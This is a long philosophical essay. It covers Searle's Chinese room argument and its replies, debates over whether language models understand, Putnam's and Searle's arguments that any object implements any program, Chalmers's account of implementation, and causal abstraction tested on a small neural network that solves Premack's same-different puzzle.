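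The pipes also change Searle's evidence. In the original room, he could report from his own point of view that he didn't understand. Here the man only operates the valves, so his ignorance matters less, and Searle's conclusion rests mainly on a feeling that water pipes can't understand anything. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn tested that feeling with a case in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would keep talking exactly as before but, if Searle is right, would at some point stop meaning anything by it. Searle can accept this without contradicting himself, but he would then have to say that people could lose all understanding of their own language without being able to tell anyone.

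Searle concludes that neither scripts nor a simulated brain would understand, and his reasoning applies equally to Block's table. It would also apply to an elegant ten-line program or one with a billion exceptions, because a person could follow either without learning Chinese. The argument therefore has no bearing on whether thinking needs neat algorithms.

Block's argument depends on what is in the book. He thinks that some systems in which people shuffle symbols would be intelligent, and that others would not be, because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among ours. But he doesn't insist on one design, and would still count Martians as intelligent if they behaved as we do but their minds worked by quite different methods.

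### Who or what would understand?

The most common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored characters and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Defenders of this reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese. But they argue that the system, rather than the man, runs the program, so we can't infer from his ignorance what running it produces.

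Searle answers that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Since the entire system would then be just a part of him, he argues, it couldn't understand anything that he didn't.

Memorising the book removes the objection that he is only a part of the system. But the last step of the answer doesn't follow, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball, which may involve brain modules that solve tensor equations, although few cricketers could solve one themselves.

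Searle says the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. This restates his conclusion. He rightly accuses his opponents of doing the same, since their only reason for crediting the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers. The case of the memorised book shows that right answers don't prove understanding, but it leaves open whether something in Searle's head understands Chinese.

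Searle also warns that if processing information is enough for a part of him to understand, then his stomach may understand too. A supporter of strong AI can say that a stomach isn't running the program for Chinese. Searle replies that people could interpret what goes in and out of the stomach however they liked, an idea he later developed into the claim that syntax is not in the physics.

Cole's questions about height and breakfast lead to a stronger reply. The answers coming out of the room would describe somebody other than Searle, with their own memories, opinions and tastes. The same book could even support a Chinese speaker and a Korean speaker with different lives, each of whom denies knowing the other's language. The two speakers can't both be identical to the man in the room, or to the room. So if running the program creates any understanding, that understanding belongs to a new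 mind distinct from whatever carries out the steps.

This reply rejects the first premise of the shorter argument, that strong AI must credit understanding to whatever runs the program. Having the person memorise the rule book doesn't answer the reply, and in 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin judged that Searle had not dealt with it adequately. But the reply only allows for a second mind and gives no independent reason to think there is one. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person's work could produce an understanding that never affects that person's own consciousness.

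Chalmers argues in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that the room may hold two mental systems in the same physical space. One is the man's own mind. The other consists of the symbols, which affect one another in the pattern that the program lays down. The man's hands carry the effects from one slip of paper to the next, but what he believes or feels makes no difference to the pattern. Any understanding of Chinese would therefore belong to the system of symbols rather than to the man.

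Chalmers also uses a parody to attack the inference from "programs are formal" to a conclusion about running them. In the parody, recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The argument confuses a recipe on paper, which has no effects, with the act of following it, which involves flour and an oven. Likewise, a program does nothing until a computer runs it, and running it is a complicated physical process.

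Searle had partly anticipated this objection when he wrote in 1980 that a formal program as such has only one causal power, to produce its own next stage when the machine is running. He held that any other powers belong to the particular material, so another machine with the same program could lack them. Chalmers thinks producing the next stage is enough if the stages are organised in the right way. The parody therefore shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow just from programs being formal, but it doesn't show that this kind of organisation amounts to understanding. Chalmers also needs an account of when a physical object has the organisation that a program describes.

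### A dark room and a crowded gym

Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked step 3 in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), which appeared in the same issue of *Scientific American* as Searle's numbered argument. They agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but said that Searle can't claim to know that syntax is never enough for semantics, since this is nearly the same as the conclusion he wants to prove.

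They give a parallel argument. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic might have put a man in a dark room and told him to wave a magnet up and down. On Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark. The critic would then conclude that electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. The magnet produces waves of the right kind, but their frequency is too low, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for anyone to see them. Nobody could have learned this by looking into the room, because it took research into how light and electromagnetic waves behave.

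The parallel shows that the apparent absence of understanding in the room is weak evidence against strong AI. Searle replies in his own article that symbols are unlike electromagnetic radiation. Radiation is a physical phenomenon and may have undiscovered powers, but the 0s and 1s of a program have no physical properties of their own, since anything can serve as a 0 or a 1. This is an objection to the idea that a program in the abstract has hidden powers, but not to Chalmers's view that the powers belong to the physical process that carries the program out.

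The Churchlands doubted for their own reasons that programs like Schank's would ever think. Signals travel roughly a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet the programs of the time took far longer than eyes and brains to recognise objects. The Churchlands concluded that applying rules to symbols one step at a time was the wrong design, and that networks of many simple units working in parallel had better prospects.

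Searle answered with the Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English. Each person does the job of one unit in such a network, and together they produce correct answers in Chinese. Nobody in the gym understands a word, and Searle says that the gym as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean. (The Russian writer Anatoly Dneprov had published a similar story in 1961. A stadium of 1,400 mathematics students pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.)

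The Churchlands think that a big enough gym full of people might understand, just as a whole brain does although no single neuron can. Searle grants this possibility but says it would have nothing to do with computation. He argues that anything computed in parallel can also be computed one step at a time, so the gym can compute nothing that the man alone in his room couldn't.

That is true of the functions they can compute. But two systems can compute the same function by different algorithms, and someone who thinks, as Block does, that understanding depends on how a system is organised won't accept that if one understands, the other must too. Searle could insist that the man imitate the network exactly, unit by unit. This would restore the equivalence but also bring back the question of whether the man's ignorance shows anything about the system he is operating.

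### A room with cameras

Some of Searle's critics at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot, with a television camera for eyes and motors to move its arms and legs. Its symbols would then have the sort of causal link to horses and hamburgers that Harnad thought symbols need. This proposal is compatible with all of Searle's premises, since it accepts that syntax isn't enough and adds these causal links. Searle is right that this gives up strong AI as he defined it.

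He also argues that the addition doesn't help. If the man were inside the robot in place of the computer, some of the characters that reached him would come from the camera, and some of those he sent out would move the legs. But nobody would have told him this, so he would see only more squiggles.

This shows that the man wouldn't learn what the symbols are about. On a causal theory of meaning he doesn't need to, because the connection gives the symbols their meaning whether or not anyone inside knows about it. Jerry Fodor argued in 1980 that a link running through a little man in the robot's head may well be the wrong kind, but that doesn't mean every link would be wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which links were right.

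The deeper disagreement is about whether meaning can exist without anyone being aware of it. Searle came to hold that a state is only really about something if it is at least potentially conscious. On this view, a camera can't give the robot's states meaning unless it also makes the robot conscious. People who reject the view don't think the man's lack of awareness shows that meaning is absent.

### Language models

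A rule book for a current language model would consist mostly of arithmetic. The man would convert the incoming characters into long lists of numbers, combine these with billions of stored numbers by multiplying and adding, and convert the result back into characters. Unlike Block's programmers, the people who built the model did not write its answers in advance, and the answers can surprise them. The book would also be far too small to hold a table of every conversation.

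Searle, who died in 2025, said in 1990 that his argument covered neural networks, and it applies equally to language models. But the argument shows at most that running a program isn't enough to make a model understand. To conclude that the computers in a data centre understand nothing, one must also show that their chips lack whatever powers enable brains to understand. Searle thought water pipes obviously lacked these powers, but he left the question open for silicon.

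In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a field still split between people who credit language models with humanlike abilities in language and thought and people who see shallow pattern matching. They trace the split to old disagreements about what language and thought are.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published an updated version of the Chinese room. Two English speakers send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies from statistical patterns alone. It has never seen any of the things they talk about, and couldn't pick one out if shown it. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. The philosopher Shannon Vallor similarly holds that a language model contains only the mathematical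 patterns that link sentences, so it knows nothing about whiskey except how sentences about whiskey are connected.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the most ambitious form of the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and an understanding of what people ask it. They advise philosophers to ignore both the octopus and the Chinese room thought experiments. They argue that hundreds of millions of people have found, by talking with ChatGPT, that it understands their questions. They think these conversations count for vastly more than the only evidence on the other side, which is some philosophers' reaction to a strange and sketchy story.

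Their criticism of the story has some force, especially where the verdict rests on a feeling about pipes or gyms. But the number of satisfied users is weaker evidence than they suggest. The people outside Searle's room are also convinced that someone inside knows Chinese, and his question is whether they are right. People have wrongly credited even very simple programs with understanding. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote one that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions. Block recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

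Cappelen and Dever also attack what they call the "Just an X" fallacy. Some sceptics argue that because a model predicts text, it is just a text predictor and so can't understand. One could as easily say that a van Gogh is just pigment in oil. This is a good objection to a common argument, but Searle's is different because he gives a reason, right or wrong, for thinking that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

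Their reply to the octopus advances the argument more. People can talk about Plato, or about Chinese mountains they have never visited, because their words connect them to those things through other speakers. They can even refer to the logician Kurt Gödel while being completely wrong about who he was. Text written by people who have seen Paris could connect a language model to Paris in the same way. If so, a speaker can refer to a thing without being able to pick it out.

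On this view, as in the robot reply, form alone is not enough, but the system also has a link with the world. Searle could again say that the system receives only more symbols. But Cappelen and Dever no longer want to base their case on any such theory. They are more confident that ChatGPT can say that Paris is the capital of France than they are of any theory of meaning, so they think the theories should change to fit. A sceptic who is confident that ChatGPT can't say this could equally argue that the theories should fit that judgment instead.

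Other recent work is more cautious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) critically examines arguments that aim to debunk the idea that language models have minds. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that what chatbots produce is meaningful, but questions the claim that ChatGPT means what it says. People sometimes say things they didn't mean, so a sentence can have a meaning that its speaker never intended. The paper agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional theories of meaning are modelled too closely on human speakers.

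The model's own answers don't settle whether it understands language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether it understood English words. When asked shortly afterwards whether Searle's argument applied to it, ChatGPT answered that the argument did apply and that it didn't truly understand meaning. Neither answer is good evidence, because the training text contains both opinions.

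Cappelen and Dever also argue that examining a network's internal mechanisms can't reveal its mental states. Block's table is a problem for this claim. If engineers opened up a chatbot and found only stored conversations, many users would stop believing that it had understood them, even though the replies they had received would be the same.

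## The wall that runs a word processor

Both sides in the argument over the Chinese room take for granted that something in the room is running a program. Searle did too in 1980, and later said he should have seen the problem with this assumption sooner. In a 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argued that an object's physical properties alone don't make it run a program, because someone also has to treat it as running one.

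### Zeros, ones and chairs

The argument starts from Alan Turing's account of a computer as a device that rewrites 0s and 1s according to rules. A laptop contains voltages that engineers treat as 0s and 1s, not the digits themselves. Other things would also work. Ned Block had described logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested a group of trained pigeons.

Supporters of the computational theory of mind liked the idea that a program can run on many different materials, but Searle thought it should worry them. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce certain physical effects, so nobody can make one out of pigeons. By contrast, anything can count as a 0 or a 1. Searle claimed that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements matched the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. By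 the textbook definition, then, the wall was running WordStar. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. It might require a program's states to cause one another, for instance, or require that people can control and reprogram the machine. But he thought this would leave a deeper problem, which was that computation is observer-relative, meaning that a thing computes only if someone treats or uses it in a certain way. Similarly, explorers might find a chair-shaped rock, but it doesn't function as a chair until someone uses it or regards it as one. Searle accepted that scientists might find a pattern of events in his brain that exactly matched his computer's text editor. He thought they still wouldn't have discovered that his brain was computing, because that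 requires someone to interpret the pattern. He concluded that "the brain is a digital computer" isn't even false, since it has no clear sense.

### A reader inside the head

The user of an ordinary computer supplies the interpretation, but a brain has no user. Searle accused cognitive scientists of tacitly assuming one. In Marr's theory of vision, for example, the visual system turns the flat image on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the scene. Searle asked who reads the description. A little person in the head, or homunculus, would need a mind of its own and so would explain nothing.

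Daniel Dennett had proposed eliminating homunculi in stages. One that can multiply 6 by 8 is replaced by some that can only add, and those by others that can only handle binary digits. The last ones just switch between two states, which takes no intelligence. Searle replied that a switch handles 0s and 1s only if someone interprets its two positions that way, so even the lowest level still needs a homunculus.

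Searle also argued that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the circuits that run it. A word processor simulates a typewriter, but typewriters don't work by running word processors, so a pattern that two systems share need not explain either of them. He contrasted explanations that rely on programs with a classic 1959 study of the frog's visual system, which used only anatomy and physiology.

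Searle's last complaint was about the idea that brains process information. When a person sees a car coming, chemical and electrical events in the brain produce a visual experience. A computer model of vision instead produces a sentence about a car, which people then read. He thought that calling both "information processing" confuses the model with the real thing.

The frog is a weaker example than Searle supposed. The passage he quoted describes a nerve fibre that fires when a sharp edge of any shape moves into its field and stops there. This describes what the fibre responds to and leaves out the chemistry. More importantly, the complaints about homunculi and causal powers both assume that nothing in a circuit's physics makes it run one program rather than another. If something does, no homunculus has to interpret the bottom level, and the program can explain what the circuit does. Searle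 only asserted that his wall contained the right pattern, but Hilary Putnam had already offered a proof that covered nearly any object.

### Seven minutes in the life of a rock

Putnam did as much as anyone to popularize functionalism before he turned against it. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he tried to prove that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) examines the proof in detail.

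Putnam began with machines that take no input. His example has two states, A and B, each leading to the other. If it runs from 12:00 to 12:07 and changes state every minute, it goes through ABABABA. Over the same seven minutes, a rock is never in exactly the same overall condition twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings constantly affect it. We can label the range of conditions it passes through in the first minute s1, in the second minute s2, and so on.

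| Minute starting | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

We can then define A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6". Under these definitions, the rock goes from A to B and back exactly when the automaton does. The same trick works for any other sequence of states. So if implementing an automaton just means passing through matching states in the right order, the rock implements every automaton.

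The states of a computer are collections, as Sprevak points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (2012), because electrical signals in many different parts of the machine can all count as the same state. This makes it hard to dismiss A and B as arbitrary collections rather than real states of the rock. Chalmers also doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would settle the matter.

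Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with input and output. He argued that any object that gives the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton that matches inputs to outputs in the same way, whatever goes on inside. That would reduce functionalism to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is being disposed to behave in certain ways. Block's table of conversations would then have as much of a mind as anyone who talks equally well.

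### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers objects that the rock matches only the record of a single run, while the automaton's table also covers what the machine would do in other circumstances. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that belongs to neither collection. The automaton might also have two more states, C and D, which lead to each other and which it visits only if it starts in one of them. Nothing in the rock would correspond to them. Similarly, a calculator that has only ever received 6 times 8 isn't multiplying unless it would also have given the right answer to 7 times 8.

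Chalmers therefore requires a counterfactual match, one that holds for what would have happened as well as for what did. Whenever the object is in a state that corresponds to A, however it got there, it must go into a state that corresponds to B. The same applies to every other line of the table.

Chalmers shows that a rock can still meet this requirement if it has a clock, a part that reliably passes through a series of different states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states count as A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at 2, they count as C, D, C, D. If someone had set the dial to 2, the rock would have passed through C and D in the right order. Most objects contain something that can serve as a clock and a dial, and Sprevak notes that a wristwatch placed inside would supply both.

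Every object with a clock and a dial thus implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers accepts this and concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they can follow only one path from any starting point, while what a person does next depends on what happens to them.

A clock and a dial can't match an automaton that takes input, because they go through the same states whatever the input is. Adding an input memory, which keeps a complete list of the inputs so far, solves the problem. Chalmers describes two machines that output 0 whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. If we give the simpler machine a dial and an input memory, each possible list of inputs puts it into a different state. We can then define each of those states as the state the prime tester would reach after the same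 inputs. The simpler machine now satisfies the whole table, including the lines for inputs it never received, so by this definition it is testing for primes, although it does no arithmetic.

Identifying which algorithm a system uses requires a stricter definition, because this one doesn't distinguish a laborious calculation from a list of questions.

### Parts that vary independently

Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial state automaton, in which each state is a list of components, like the cells of a spreadsheet. The table gives the next value of each component, which may depend on the values of the others. An object that implements the automaton must have a separate part for each component, and its parts must follow the table from every combination of states they could be in.

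Suppose there are three parts, and we try the old trick by giving each its own input memory. As long as nobody interferes, we can define the contents of each memory as whatever value the automaton requires. But if the second part had been in a different state, the automaton would usually require the first part to change differently. The first part has no record of the second, so it would change just as it did before, and the system would no longer match the automaton.

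To avoid this, every part must copy the contents of all three parts at every step, which makes its record at least three times as long. After 100 steps the record has grown by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. With more components the growth is faster. Chalmers estimates that a system that imitated a brain this way would reach the edge of the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. A wall could therefore match WordStar only if its parts really affected one another as the program requires, and they almost certainly don't.

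One object can still implement many automata. Everything implements an automaton with a single state, and a computer often runs several programs at once. Saying that a brain runs a particular complicated program is therefore much more informative than saying only that it computes something.

Chalmers admits two problems with the account. First, it still counts the exploding system as a genuine implementation. He thinks it shouldn't, even though no such system could exist, and suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he doesn't spell out what that would mean. Second, the account requires each component to occupy its own region of space, which is too strict because computers move data around their memories as space becomes free. He still needs some requirement of this kind, because if any collection of overall states could count as a component, a combinatorial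 automaton would be as easy to match as a simple one.

Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account depends mostly on this independence of the parts, which nobody has explained properly. Independent components don't need separate regions, since radio signals at different frequencies can occupy the same space, and some early computers stored data as pulses that followed one another through mercury. Sprevak also argues that separate regions aren't enough. We could divide a rock into adjoining regions, apply Putnam's trick to each one, and treat whatever crosses the borders as input and output. Sprevak says that it is "not hard" to make this match hold counterfactually but doesn't show how. Chalmers's false implementation becomes unmanageably large at that step, so the claim that a rock could still pass remains unproven.

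Sprevak also objects that such a description leaves out the difference between a Turing machine's head, which follows rules, and its tape, which holds data. A combinatorial automaton puts both into one long list without distinguishing them, so a device could match the list without working as a Turing machine does.

### Branches that nobody takes

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replied to Chalmers that what would have happened can't matter to experience. One example is a machine described by Turing, a wheel that turns by a third of a circle every second unless a brake is on, and lights a lamp in one of its three positions. The machine's table has branches because the next position depends on the brake. But if we know that the brake will stay off, the wheel simply cycles through its three positions, and Putnam's method can match it to any device that counts upwards, such as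 the milometer of a moving car.

Suppose that a robot has experiences because of the program it runs, and that for some time it looks only at a red square. Since we know its input, we can delete the branches of the program that it won't use, one at a time. No deletion changes what the robot does. It would be strange if its experience of red faded because we deleted an instruction it was never going to follow. By the end, the program has only one path left, which a rock can match. Bishop concludes that if the robot has experiences, so does the rock.

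According to Bishop, Chalmers objected that the stripped robot no longer responds to input and is merely clockwork. Bishop answered that a broken camera could also stop an otherwise intact robot from responding, by leaving a picture of the red square stuck in its memory. That surely wouldn't change its experience. But the robot with the broken camera, unlike the stripped one, still has all its branches and would react if the picture in its memory changed. The stripped robot also differs from a rock, because its separate parts still act on one another to produce each step, whereas the rock has only a series of overall conditions that someone has sorted into groups.

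Even so, the deletions are a problem for anyone who thinks that experience depends on computation as Chalmers defines it. Tim Maudlin raised a similar difficulty in 1989, and Chalmers says it needs an in-depth treatment of its own. The deletions are not a problem for Chalmers's account of what it is to run a program, because a machine that would have ignored every key except the ones its user happened to press isn't running a word processor.

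### Computing in the translation

Another argument against the rock is that the computing happens outside it. Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, observes that Putnam's method works equally well on the whole numbers. If 1 is paired with a program's first state, 2 with its second and so on, the numbers "implement" the program. But someone has to run the program to find its states before writing down the pairs, so all the computing is done in that run. By contrast, the translation between two real computers can be much simpler than the computation it translates.

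A reader of the post objected that nobody has to write the translation down. If a pattern is in the rock, it is there whether or not anyone works it out, just as a brain works without an interpreter. This is a fair objection to the idea that the computing must have taken place somewhere else, but it doesn't affect the point about how complicated the translation is. Another reader suggested measuring that complexity by comparing two programs. The first is the shortest program that could print a full record of one second in a brain. The second is the shortest that could print the same record when given a record of swirling sand. If the second program is hardly any shorter, the sand has supplied almost none of the structure. The reader noted that the result depends on how one writes the two records. Some limit on translations is necessary, and not only for rocks, since a 2025 theorem shows that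 without one researchers can match almost any neural network to any algorithm.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for one limit that suits every case, because the right way to group states depends on what people are trying to build or explain. They compare computing with counting. Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1884 that a pile of playing cards has no number until we say what we are counting, because it may be one pack or 52 cards. Counting still isn't trivial, because once someone asks how many cards there are, only one answer is right. Likewise, once engineers decide to treat voltages near 0 as one state and voltages near 3 as the other, whether a chip adds correctly is a matter of fact. A rock may also add correctly under some bizarre grouping of its states, but that isn't the grouping anyone was asking about.

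This describes scientific practice well and gives scientists a good defence against the charge that computational explanations are empty. It doesn't answer Searle, because on this view too, a thing computes only relative to a way of regarding it. That is a problem for anyone who also believes that creatures have minds because of the computations in their brains, because whether a bat has a mind can't depend on what is useful to the people who study bats. As Sprevak argues, cognitive science can't explain minds in non-mental terms if computation depends on people's beliefs and interests.

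### One gate, two functions

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) defends Searle's deeper point by arguing that computation needs a conscious "mapmaker" to divide continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. If so, computation presupposes experience and can't produce it. Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind but isn't speaking for the company, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

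Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, support the same conclusion with a simple electronic gate:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V |

If 5 volts stands for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. If 0 volts stands for "true", the output is true when at least one input is true, so the same gate computes OR. Nothing in the gate makes either reading more correct. In a footnote, Bishop and Nasuto grant that a more complex system allows fewer consistent readings. But some ambiguity always remains, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout a circuit of any size turns every AND into an OR and gives another consistent reading.

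Under either reading, though, the gate's output is high only when both inputs are high, and raising the second input while the first is at 5 volts raises the output. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) base their reply to Searle and Lerchner on this difference between names and causal organisation. They accept that the names are arbitrary and that researchers need theory to decide where a system begins and ends, what to measure and which changes to try. But these decisions, unlike the names, can be wrong. Someone who grouped the gate's voltages into "below 6" and "above 6", for example, would miss that its output depends on its inputs. Ma and Kanai argue that once researchers have made these decisions well, the system's own responses determine the right level of detail for describing it.

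They apply this to Lerchner's example of a sequence of voltages that one person could read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and another as stock prices. Putnam's rock provides only one sequence. A working mechanism would also have produced many other sequences if someone had interfered with it, and these rule out most descriptions.

A follower of Lerchner could answer that deciding which changes to try is just another way of drawing a map. Bishop and Nasuto similarly say that a well-drawn map is still only a map. But this is true of every science. Searle himself thought that hearts intrinsically pump blood. Describing a heart as a pump means ignoring its electrical activity and hormones, yet hearts pumped blood before anyone described them. By that standard, the organisation that Chalmers requires is intrinsic too. Searle came close to agreeing when he allowed that scientists could discover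 a text editor's pattern in his brain.

His complaint about causal powers is also much weaker. A program adds no causal force to the circuits, but if its pattern would still hold under different conditions, we can use it to predict what would happen if we changed one of the parts. We can't do that with a mere resemblance. This is also why typewriters don't run word processors. They have no stored text that someone could alter to change what they print.

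Searle's argument is stronger when it concerns what the states stand for. Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program that could equally control the coloured lights in an art installation, much as a cash register's numbers could stand for sheep. Chalmers doesn't claim that his account of implementation settles such questions. He calls it the easy half of the story, and says the harder half is showing that the properties a computational description picks out are the ones that give rise to minds.

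Evolution might determine what a brain computes, as users do for a computer. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski has argued that natural selection gives an evolved mechanism its computational function without any interpreter. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection favours mechanisms that help an animal survive and doesn't determine whether to describe them as AND or OR. They are right about the gate, but a state's meaning may not depend on that choice. If a state means whatever it evolved to respond to, as some causal theories of meaning hold, a cell in a frog's eye could signal a fly regardless of which voltage we call "true".

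## A small neural network that compares two pairs

Chalmers's account of implementation needs some limit on how freely people may translate a system's physical states into the states of a program. A proposed limit is hard to test on a brain and even harder to test on a wall. Testing it on an artificial neural network is much easier, because researchers can read and change the value of any unit.

One of the simplest cases is a puzzle the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The solver sees two pairs of things and has to judge whether both pairs stand in the same relation. Two squares and two smiling faces match, because the members of each pair are the same. A square and a circle match a smile and a frown, because the members of each pair differ. Two squares don't match a smile and a frown. Humans and chimpanzees can solve the puzzle, but pigeons and other primates haven't. Some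 researchers concluded that solving it requires a mind that works with symbols, and that neural networks would never learn to solve it for unfamiliar objects. Networks have since done so, which raises the question of whether they use the procedure the psychologists had in mind.

### Three gates and thirteen units

That procedure needs only one kind of part, a gate that outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they aren't. One gate compares the first pair, another compares the second pair, and a third compares their results.

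*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network of thirteen units that carries out this algorithm. Four units hold the inputs, x₁ to x₄, each of which is 0 or 1. These values could stand for square or circle in the first pair and smile or frown in the second. Every other unit multiplies the values it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative.

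| Row | What the units compute |
|---|---|
| First | max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃) |
| Second | max(0, d₁ − d₂), max(0, d₂ − d₁), d₁, d₂ |
| Output | max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 0.99 × unit 3 − 0.99 × unit 4), using the second row |

In the second row, d₁ adds the first two units in the row above. It is 0 if the members of the first pair are the same and 1 if they differ. Similarly, d₂ adds the other two units to show whether the members of the second pair differ. The output is 0 when the pairs match and 0.01 when they don't.

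On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), for example, the two members of each pair are the same. Every unit in both rows is 0, so the output is 0, a match. On (1, 0, 0, 0), the members of the first pair differ. The first row is (1, 0, 0, 0), the second row is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a mismatch.

A table with sixteen entries would give the same answers, but if the network uses the three-gate algorithm, it must also contain the algorithm's intermediate results. The first two units of the first row look like the result of comparing the first pair, because both are 0 when the pair's members are the same. We can check this by changing them and seeing what happens.

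### Swapping in part of another run

An interchange intervention runs a network on one input while giving part of it the values it would have on another input. Suppose the network is running on (1, 1, 0, 0), and we replace the values of the two first-pair units with their values on (1, 0, 0, 0). In the algorithm, this means changing the first gate's result to "different" and leaving the second's as "same", so the final answer should change to a mismatch. In the network, the first row becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and the output changes from 0 to 0.01, which agrees with the algorithm.

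That swap happens to put the network in the same state as the second input would. A more demanding test combines two inputs that are both matches. On (1, 0, 0, 1), the members of both pairs differ and the output is 0. If we take the first-pair units from (1, 1, 0, 0), the algorithm predicts a mismatch, although neither input would produce one on its own. The first row becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), the second row (0, 1, 0, 1), and the output 0.01. The prediction is right for all 256 ways to choose the two inputs.

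The three-gate algorithm is therefore a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler model that correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the matching parts of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the general theory. Its central condition is that

τ(run(N, i)) = run(A, ω(i))

where N is the network, A is the algorithm, i is a change to the network and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. The translation τ is the alignment map, which turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. In the hand-built network, it reads the first-pair units as "same" if they are equal, and the output as "match" if it is 0. Real networks seldom fit an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

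Swaps can catch mistakes that observation would miss. The third unit in the second row equals d₁, so we can always tell from it whether the members of the first pair are the same. But if we replace only this unit's value, using (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source and (1, 1, 0, 0) as the input, the output stays at 0 even though the algorithm predicts a mismatch. Fixing the unit at 0 would change none of the network's sixteen answers. The unit matters only in the fuller version of the network in *Causal Abstraction*, which represents each object by two random numbers. There, the objects in one pair can differ by, say, 3 and those in the other by 1, and the subtraction stops the network from treating this as a mismatch.

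Swaps can also mislead. In the hand-built network, swapping the first-pair units always gives a first row that some input would produce. In a trained network, mixing two runs may create a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that such states are common across a wide range of methods. They are sometimes harmless, but can also trigger behaviour that plays no part in the network's normal operation.

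### Tilted axes

Finding the algorithm in a network built to contain it proves little about networks that learn. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on the puzzle, with a list of random numbers for each object. The networks answered perfectly, even for new objects. But when the researchers looked for the two comparisons in separate groups of units, the best matches had interchange accuracies of only 60% and 73%, depending on the search method, compared with 50% for guessing.

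The search failed because trained networks usually have distributed representations, in which each unit takes part in carrying several pieces of information. The researchers illustrate this with a tiny network that reports whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. It has two middle units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Suppose we run it on (0, 1) but replace h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1). If h₁ stood for x₁, the output should change to yes. But h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the total is only 1.54 and the output stays no.

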